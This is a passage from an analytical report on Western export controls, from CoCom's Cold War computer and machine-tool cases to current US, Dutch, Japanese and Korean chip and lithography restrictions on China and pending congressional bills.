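Under CoCom's unanimity rule, a member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the committee for an exception, a one-time permission, and show that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. One objection could block the request, but the committee could not punish a member that sold anyway. The committee had a budget of about $500,000 a year and kept its proceedings secret, partly to protect member governments from political opposition at home, as Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. During the détente of the 1970s, it received thousands of requests for exceptions each year, many of them from the United States.

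### Computers for China, 1968 to 1982

The best-documented case of allied rivalry over computers concerns China. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) reconstructs it from Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French records. In the late 1960s, CoCom's members restricted exports of 42 items, including computers, more tightly to China than to the Soviet Union, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. At a meeting in autumn 1968, the American delegation went further and declared that "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported there". It argued that computers could improve warhead yields and missile accuracy.

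Japan had already told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls on computer exports to China. In November 1968 the British delegate proposed relaxing the rules for machines not intended for space or weapons work, citing civilian uses such as geological prospecting and census-taking. The United States objected again. Two months later, British officials told the Americans they could accept stricter controls on component technology and production equipment, but not on finished computers.

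The British and Japanese governments both had young computer industries to protect. Britain was paying around half the cost of private research under a scheme for high-performance computers, and Japan's trade ministry was encouraging firms such as Fujitsu and Hitachi to challenge the American company IBM. France later spent several times as much as Britain. These companies needed customers abroad to recover such costs, and few large markets were as untapped as China's.

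American companies wanted the rules relaxed too. The State Department concluded in March 1972 that the special restrictions on China hurt the United States more than its allies, because the embargo covered the more sophisticated American machines but not the simpler ones that other countries made. The members had abolished ChinCom, the committee for trade with China, that January. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from the special list, leaving only the computer.

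The 1973 oil crisis gave the allies a stronger reason to sell China computers. China had oil and needed computers to process seismic surveys, and its largest oilfield, Daqing, had only two analogue computers in 1963. In February 1974, the French and Canadian subsidiaries of an American company, Control Data Corporation (CDC), began competing to sell China a Cyber computer for offshore exploration. The French subsidiary won the sale, signing a $6.7 million contract after six months.

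The French needed American approval to deliver the machine, a Cyber 172. It was an American design, so CDC France had to apply for an American licence through its parent company, and the American delegate could also object in CoCom. Washington had recently refused, in September 1975, to let the American maker Burroughs sell China a B-7700, although Burroughs insisted that the machine was no more powerful than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The B-7700 could serve many purposes, including metallurgy, and American officials wanted strict on-site checks that China would not accept. The Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated but would process only seismic data, so officials kept the application open while France pressed them to decide.

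The rest of the negotiation was about safeguards. The Chinese importer declined to say who would use the computer and for what. The State Department eventually accepted a letter containing most of this information in place of a formal end-user statement. In March 1976 the Commerce Department asked for a condition restricting the computer's use at the seismic centre for at least three years, which the Chinese would not accept. CDC suggested a service agreement instead, with one technician on site for 18 months and possible visits afterwards. China agreed in principle but did not give the technician unrestricted access. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer reached China in September 1979. It was far larger than any a capitalist company had previously sold there. Because it could run for many years, one technician with limited access for 18 months was a weak check on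 its use.

By 1978 the allies were disputing which country should request CoCom's approval for a sale. When the United States sought approval for an IBM 370/138 bound for a factory in Shenyang, Japan objected that it should make the request, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM Japan assembled the machine. West Germany agreed. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one for the same sale, and CoCom approved it. A few months later West Germany asked to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities, and Japan reluctantly consented because it had no compelling reason to refuse.

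In 1968 the American position was that China should get no computers at all. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington proposed that CoCom treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, and the other members broadly agreed. At the meeting that discussed the change, the French delegate also asked the United States to release three licences it had been holding up. In 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to let each other's companies sell China the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180, both powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

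Gong attributes the change to a mixture of competition and cooperation among the allies. But Britain and Japan had pressed for relaxation since 1968, and most of it came only after Washington decided that China was useful against Moscow. Until then, the American veto delayed sales. The Cyber 172 arrived about five years after the contract, and the B-7700 never arrived. These delays mattered, but the veto could cause them because the best machines contained American technology. When an ally had its own product and was willing to ignore the committee, the veto had little effect. In 1972, for example, French sellers used a Swiss subsidiary to send China a restricted instrument for tracking missiles.

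### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French machines

The sales to China mostly went through the committee, but the most notorious sale to the Soviet Union did not. In the early 1980s Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, wanted machines that could mill large ship propellers smoothly enough to make submarines quieter. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the deal.

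King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two sales by Toshiba Machine. In April 1981 the company sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The machines controlled nine axes of movement at once, and CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for less capable machines. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines for $10.7 million, this time with five axes, and disguised them as drilling equipment.

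*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Toshiba turned down Soviet approaches at first, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente was then in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well. Toshiba had an interest in this version of events. It was defending a $2.3 billion share of the American electronics market when it announced that the French firm Forest Line might have sold such machines first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But Norwegian police found a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over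 ten years. Some of those sales may have been legal, since CoCom allowed simpler models. Of the countries involved, only West Germany had answered Norway's requests for cooperation, and officials at the Norwegian trade ministry had destroyed important documents.

The eight Toshiba machines sold for about $28 million. The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, and other estimates went as high as $100 billion. The range suggests that nobody could measure the harm very well. Even at the lowest estimate, a company's own calculation was no safeguard, because the revenue went to Japanese shareholders while the US Navy bore most of the cost.

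The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Members of Congress wanted harsher penalties. One publicly smashed a Toshiba radio, and one bill would have banned all Toshiba imports for at least two years. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions in a September 1987 statement, arguing that the real fault lay in national control systems and that allied governments had to repair them (Reagan Library 1987). The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* reports that the agency briefed the White House and State Department in August 1987 on strong but inconclusive evidence linking the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, to microelectronics transfers to Eastern Europe since at least 1979.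 Congress eventually settled for a narrower penalty, and an executive order barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years (National Archives).

### When Washington penalised its allies

Tokyo was willing to punish Toshiba Machine for breaking a rule that Japan had accepted. Washington caused a much worse quarrel when it punished European companies for breaking a rule that their governments had rejected.

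In the early 1980s, Western European countries were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and later applied them to foreign companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of Reagan, said she had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister warned that the policy could be "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance".

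One of the companies was John Brown Engineering in Scotland, which built gas turbines with know-how and components from the American company General Electric. Gong notes that in 1971 the British government asked for and received a special American licence for John Brown to sell such turbines to China. In 1982 the British government forbade the company to comply with the American ban, and John Brown shipped its turbines to the Soviet Union. Other European governments also told their companies to honour their contracts. Washington lifted the sanctions that November, and the embargo had hardly affected the Soviet Union.

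The two disputes suggest that allies will accept punishment for breaking common rules more readily than they will accept rules made in Washington. Such rules can also hurt American companies. When Washington restricted satellite exports, foreign firms redesigned their products to avoid American parts, and the American share of the satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

### What the suppliers restrict now

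The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light of a longer wavelength. The best are "immersion" models, which have water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Netherlands has required export licences for the more advanced immersion machines since September 2023, and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno, for *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that the Dutch agreed to the limits only "under significant duress". When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government declined to get involved. In 2025 the Trump administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, from sending staff to maintain machines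 in Chinese plants.

Japan placed 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under licence in July 2023. Its rules do not mention China, but exporters need individual licences for most destinations outside a list of friendly countries, which does not include China. Japan resisted an American request to also cover chipmaking chemicals, a major Japanese export.

South Korean companies have cut their sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American regulations. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Seoul had passed no equivalent law by September 2025. This matters most for high-bandwidth memory, since two of the three main makers are Korean and only an American rule stops them from selling it to China. Taiwan has gone further, adding Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to a list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply in June 2025. Its manufacturers still serve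 other Chinese customers, and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing told the researcher Christina Knight that they sent advanced chip designs to TSMC for manufacture.

### Plant waivers and stockpiles

South Korean and Taiwanese companies also own chip plants in China, which would decay without new machines and parts. The Biden administration therefore gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their Chinese plants with otherwise restricted technology, except the most advanced. SK Hynix's chairman had said the company could not recover from losing the Chinese market. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that Washington put coalition unity ahead of a stronger embargo.

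In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the open-ended waivers at the end of the year. It then granted the companies annual licences for 2026. Annual licences give Washington more control, because it can refuse to renew them, but the companies must plan factories that operate for decades without knowing whether they will get the next licence.

A waiver may do little damage if the foreign owner keeps control of the plant and the chips go to ordinary customers. But it keeps skilled workers and suppliers in China and gives other companies a precedent to cite. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on what Seoul and Taipei would have done without the waivers, which is hard to know.

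The delay between the American and allied rules probably did more damage. The United States announced its restrictions on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but the Japanese rules took effect nine months later and the Dutch rules about 11 months later. Chinese companies used the time to buy lithography machines, chemicals and other supplies. According to ASML's annual reports, its sales to China were €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase, because ASML was also filling a backlog of old orders, and many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips. But sales kept rising after the Dutch rules took effect, which suggests that buyers expected further restrictions and wanted to buy before they arrived.

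CoCom had an advantage because its decisions applied to every member at the same time. A gap between allies' controls does more harm with chipmaking machines than with chips, because an AI chip is out of date in a few years, while a lithography machine can print chips for decades if somebody maintains it. That is why servicing machines already in China has become as contentious as selling new ones.

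### Minerals as a counter-threat

China can retaliate against countries that cooperate with US export controls. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which manufacturers need for chips, batteries and military equipment. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its new export rules, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence. In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its export controls, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

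Beijing has also pressed countries that try to stay neutral. It told South Korea that companies selling American military contractors equipment made with Chinese rare earths would lose access to those minerals. In Germany, fear of retaliation is the main argument against a tougher policy. The Soviet Union sold Western Europe gas and other raw materials, but it never had this kind of leverage over the industries that the embargo was meant to protect.

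A mineral ban penalizes suppliers for obeying the embargo. It makes every supplier less willing to comply, because it raises the amount that the harm and the American penalty described above must together exceed.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, a bill dated 2 April that would set the allies a deadline. As introduced, it would require American officials to list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make in large volumes at close to the market leader's quality. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance. The officials would then ask allied governments to ban exports of this equipment to those countries, and to deny licences for selling to or servicing plants that make advanced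 chips there.

Allies would have 150 days to comply, and officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. The United States would then claim jurisdiction over the exports of any country that had not complied. This would cover any foreign machine with more than "zero percent" controlled American content, and any machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly all modern machines would be covered. "Servicing" would include remote software updates, training and advice. If an ally later adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its own for that country.

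The bill also has exemptions. Foreign-owned plants already in China could still receive equipment, which would write something like the Korean and Taiwanese waivers into law. Lawmakers have since dropped a blanket ban on one class of etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the deadline as the end of a grace period. Washington used to act first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow, and Congress has lost patience. But if the deadline were published, Chinese buyers would also know how long they had left. With the extension, that could be eight months, not much shorter than the gap of 2022 and 2023. The drafters knew this, since an extension would require officials to report on how they were preventing stockpiling.

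The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, and supporters have since attached it to the annual defence bill. Opposition grew as that bill neared a vote. The Dutch government called the measure's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised Politico's reporting. Germany has a stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed".

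Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris two days later, while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke of solidarity with member states under economic pressure. Chen (2026) reported the remarks in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, published by the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced that he would also appeal directly to Congress.

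The bill's prospects are uncertain. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who favours restrictions on China, thinks the MATCH Act is too broad and may have to wait until next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

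### Is cooperation harder now?

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that even CoCom, whose members quarreled constantly, worked in easier conditions than today's. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced their sense of threat. Today's suppliers differ in how they view China. Japan has a territorial dispute with Beijing and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China and about being drawn into a war. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat.

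Trade with China is a larger obstacle. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The present coalition also lacks CoCom's regular meetings and common control lists. The export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a new formal body. Lind and Mastanduno advise against one because it would force governments to choose sides openly, and some, perhaps including South Korea, might refuse to join.

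In terms of the inequality, they are saying that *h* has fallen for most suppliers while *M* has risen. Those who think the controls can hold reply mainly that there are now fewer suppliers and that *p* is larger. In the 1970s, American, Japanese, British, French and West German companies could all build a useful computer. Today one company makes extreme ultraviolet machines, two (ASML and Japan's Nikon) make immersion DUV machines, and three make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so Washington has to persuade far fewer governments. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claims that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably will not be able to "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) also treat access to this equipment as critical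 to China's military ambitions and urge Washington to rally its partners.

The example of the three countries assumed that each could build the whole product alone, but ASML needs German optics and lasers and American light sources for its machines. A refusal by the Netherlands, Germany or the United States could therefore stop production. When a product depends on parts from several countries, the strictest supplier can decide the outcome, rather than the one least willing to restrict sales. The Cyber 172 was an early example, because France had the contract but needed an American licence.

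China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, but if Washington cut the company off from American technology, it might be unable to build its best machines for anyone. On paper, ASML would obey. But American chipmakers and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, rely on ASML's machines and engineers, so carrying out the threat would also damage the American AI industry. The Europeans defied such a threat in 1982, and Washington gave way. The threat is probably stronger now, because ASML could not replace its American parts as easily as John Brown could finish an existing order. Still, the satellite makers' response suggests that the threat may weaken with use.

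Washington's bargaining power is strongest for a few kinds of machine. It is weaker for cleaning, etching and deposition equipment, which many more companies make, including Chinese ones. The American position is also less firm than a deadline would imply. A Dutch minister asked to give up sales of older lithography machines can point out that American officials have been willing since January to consider export licences for Nvidia's H200.

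## When Washington changes its own rules

CoCom's members could have made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when American officials argued for a strict embargo while filing many of the requests for exceptions themselves. A government can undermine its own controls by allowing exports it had restricted, or by restricting so many goods and firms that its officials cannot enforce the rules. Washington did both during the Cold War and has done both since 2022.

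### Exceptions, sanctions and personal computers

In 1972 the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder, a Vermont machine-tool company, sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings. Ballistic missiles steer by gyroscopes, which spin on such bearings. Rough bearings make a gyroscope drift, and a small drift while the engines are firing can put a warhead far off target. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the machines "likely" helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance, but Soviet engineers were also improving accuracy in other ways, so nobody can say how much the sale contributed. Routine exceptions probably did CoCom more harm than this one. As Washington asked for more of them, other members did too, and some sold without asking.

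Presidents also tightened controls for reasons that had little to do with Soviet weapons. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Some of Carter's advisers wanted to control goods that CoCom allowed, including oil-exploration equipment and common computer products, to influence Soviet behaviour. At other times, State Department officials wanted to ease controls to encourage Moscow to sign arms control agreements. Exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy because they could not tell whether a contract they signed would still be legal at delivery. The target of such controls can also stock up whenever they are lifted.

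American officials made the opposite mistake with personal computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they urged CoCom to tighten restrictions on them, including models in ordinary commercial use. The Defense Department insisted on keeping the controls in the 1980s, although *The Economist* noted that the computers "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Soviet buyers could get one in almost any Western city, so the controls mostly created paperwork for exporters and took up officials' time.

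### Why the list keeps growing

Lind and Mastanduno think control lists tend to grow even when governments intend to keep them short. Part of the reason is that civilian and military technology overlap. A 1976 Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, argued that the United States should worry less about selling products than about selling the know-how to make them. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including software and computer networking. The Bucy Report favoured controlling even computers for commercial use, because familiarity with them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

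Crises and domestic politics also push Washington to change its rules. Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. Members of Congress publicised the trucks, and control officials learned that they would suffer more for approving a bad sale than for refusing a good one. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List. The November 2026 rule on rented chips was under discussion before the revelations about Nvidia and Megaspeed, but it appeared within days of them. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal.

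Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, promised a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence", but a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". In October 2023 the Biden administration extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The second Trump administration put 80 more Chinese firms on the Entity List in its first few months.

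A long list weakens enforcement if the agency's budget does not grow with it. A trader will probably obey a rule only if

*q* × *F* > *g*,

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose an agency can check 1,000 shipments a year. If 10,000 shipments need licences, it can check one in ten, and a penalty of just over $10 million will deter someone who stands to gain $1 million. If the list grows until 50,000 shipments need licences, the penalty has to exceed $50 million. Real inspectors concentrate on suspicious shipments, which softens the effect, but a longer list also makes it harder to notice which shipments are suspicious.

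The Cold War evidence for this argument is mixed. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo, and worse in the following two decades. But CoCom also granted exceptions in large numbers in the 1970s, and the arms race was becoming more dependent on technology, so longer control lists were only one possible cause of the decline. Some of the recent growth in controls also fixed problems in earlier rules. Without the October 2023 extension to chips just under the 2022 limits, the original control would have been nearly useless.

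Expanding export controls is more worrying when the government does not intend to keep the new rule. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which covered listed firms' subsidiaries, after two months. Sellers had to start investigating who owned their customers for a rule that soon stopped applying, and Beijing learned that it could bargain over new restrictions.

### The H20 and the H200

Washington has been just as changeable on Nvidia's weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the American limits. In spring 2025 the Trump administration restricted the chip, along with American chip-design software, but by August it had allowed sales of both, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that using controls as "negotiating chits" compromises the aim of reducing the adversary's military power. Khawam (2026), in *Congress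 Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the reversals as a departure from the long-standing position that security controls are not negotiable. The State Department's Cold War proposals suggest this position was never entirely firm.

Trump allowed the sale of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, in December 2025 after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The chips go from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to the United States for testing before going to China, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics have questioned whether this tariff is legal. Exporters also have to certify that their Chinese customers vet their own users well enough to keep the chips from the military.

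Khawam reports that the January 2026 rule's cap of half of American sales would allow nearly 900,000 chips, about twice the number of equivalent chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If China received all of them on top of its own production, its new supply would triple. If that continued until its whole stock had tripled, the delay in compute would shrink by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 doublings, which is 1.6 years if the stock China would have without controls doubles every year. The true effect would be smaller because smuggled and rented chips already add to China's supply, but the exports allowed by this rule could matter more than years of smuggling.

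China has received far fewer chips than that. By May Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. In July it also cleared the server maker Maginfra and a subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE, according to the news site Forkast. But Beijing would not approve large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That is enough for a serious training cluster, though a smaller one than Meta used for Llama 3.1.

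According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, although several accounts of his December testimony still called him chief executive.

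The $2.4 billion seems too small for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would cost about $18 billion at roughly $30,000 each. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in earlier quarters, or intermediaries may hold chips that Nvidia did not count as sales to China. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high.

Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered weaker chips that comply with the export rules and need no such deal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These figures are for orders rather than deliveries, and large buyers seldom pay the list price, but they suggest that the H200 is only part of the trade in permitted chips.

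### The case for selling

David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI "czar", argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips writes its programs with Nvidia's software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes months of engineers' time. If the developer cannot buy from Nvidia, it has to switch, and its engineers' work then improves Huawei's software for the next customer. On this view, the controls give Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon the captive customers they need to catch up. Sales would also bring money to American chipmakers and the Treasury, and would give Washington a supply it could cut off in a crisis. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

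James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, reached a similar view by studying older controls. In *The End of Export Controls*, written when he worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he advises selling chips to China but not the equipment to make them. He thinks the equipment controls set China back years, while the limits on chips sped up its efforts to build a substitute. He argues that China's own chips were worse than American ones but good enough.

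Lewis gives more examples in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Washington limited exports of encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies were displacing American ones until then. It refused to sell Turkey drones, and Turkey developed its own, which now compete with American ones around the world. After the Toshiba affair, Washington tightened controls on machine tools, and Lewis says this drove American toolmakers out of business. That example is weaker, because Japanese companies were also beating American toolmakers in the United States, where export controls did not apply. The drone case is a closer parallel, though an advanced AI chip is much harder to copy than a drone.

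### The case against

McGuire thinks the January rule's safeguards show why the sales are a mistake. He argues that no policy can let many AI chips into China and also be practical, enforceable and safe for American security, so Washington should allow no sales. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security object more narrowly that officials would struggle to verify the exporters' certificates. Buyers can move the chips once they are in China, and the Defense Department already lists one approved customer, Tencent, as a Chinese military company.

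Opponents also believe computing power is what China lacks most. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. In January Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within five years at no more than 20%, and mainly blamed the shortage of compute. Chinese companies that want to import chips have an interest in emphasising the shortage, but they have also been willing to pay high prices for chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

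American AI companies have an interest too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips. Outside the industry, Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot credibly seek to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

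### Evidence that would help to decide

The two camps disagree mostly about whether an imported Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. If Chinese factories can sell every AI chip they make, an import adds almost a whole chip to China's supply and takes no sales from Huawei. If Huawei has unsold chips, the import may take a customer from it. The tripling of server prices suggests that Chinese factories could sell every AI chip they made in 2026. Rising stocks of unsold Huawei chips, or price cuts, would strengthen the case for selling Nvidia chips to China.

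Beijing's behaviour can support either side. Its reluctance to admit H200s suggests that officials feared for Chinese chipmakers, as Sacks would expect. But American approval alone cannot weaken Huawei, because Beijing can decide how many chips to admit. According to The Information, officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That would give China much of the benefit of the best imports and still guarantee Huawei a market. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

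McGuire considered the refusals "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That was plausible early in the year, but the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that by November Beijing was willing to leave Chinese companies short of chips for months. It may have been both bargaining and protecting Huawei.

The claim about software is easier to test. Researchers could count the new Chinese models trained on Huawei chips, and the common programming tools that run well on those chips, before and after each change in American policy. If developers went back to Nvidia whenever sales resumed and dropped their work on Huawei's software, the argument for keeping them on American technology would look strong. If they kept developing for both, the imports would mostly just add compute. The H20 reversal should have been a useful experiment, but Beijing discouraged purchases soon after Washington allowed them.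 The frequent reversals also give Chinese companies a reason to keep their models able to run on Huawei chips, however good Nvidia's chips are.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Many in Congress want to make it harder for a president to loosen the rules. Their first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a version in the Senate on 30 April, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Banks got it into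 the Senate's defence bill in July.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval the bill's supporters needed to attach it to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the Act to become law by the end of the year, though it had not as of 6 December.

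The Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the House committee's text had set a minimum of two years. If the bill becomes law this month, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, and no president could lift it sooner in a trade deal without new legislation. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

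The H200 would get weaker protection. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for chips below the Blackwell level, under a procedure the drafters copied from arms sales. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that procedure and have never blocked a sale, because a president can veto the resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The main effect of the rule may therefore be publicity. An administration that had to announce every large sale a month ahead might make fewer of them, and senators could extract conditions. Under Banks's Senate version, the Commerce Department would also have to certify that the buyer would not support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). That certificate would be no easier to verify than the ones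 exporters sign now.

Khawam doubts that Congress should ban even the best chips, since a ban can outlast the reasons for it, and prefers a review of each sale. McGuire wants the ban because it would prevent "backsliding". The House committee also wrote its text to stop chipmakers from designing around the ban. The text would have banned sales to China of any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and exceeded the lower, H200-class performance limits, and it would have barred the Commerce Department from changing those limits for at least two years. Freezing the limits would keep a president from raising them to please Beijing, but it would also prevent officials from adjusting them as chips improve.

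## Performance thresholds overtaken by technology

Officials have to keep adjusting chip limits because computers improve much faster than regulations change. Exporters must be able to tell which computers are restricted, so the rule needs a formula that scores every machine, a threshold above which a machine needs a licence, and a list of the countries or buyers to which the threshold applies. Exporters can then work out the score from the manufacturer's published specifications.

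A performance threshold can fail in two ways. Ordinary products may improve until they exceed it, so officials end up licensing office computers. A buyer may also connect many machines that each fall below the threshold into a system that far exceeds it. Raising the threshold to exempt ordinary products makes the second problem worse, because the buyer can then connect more powerful machines.

### The limits of the 1990s

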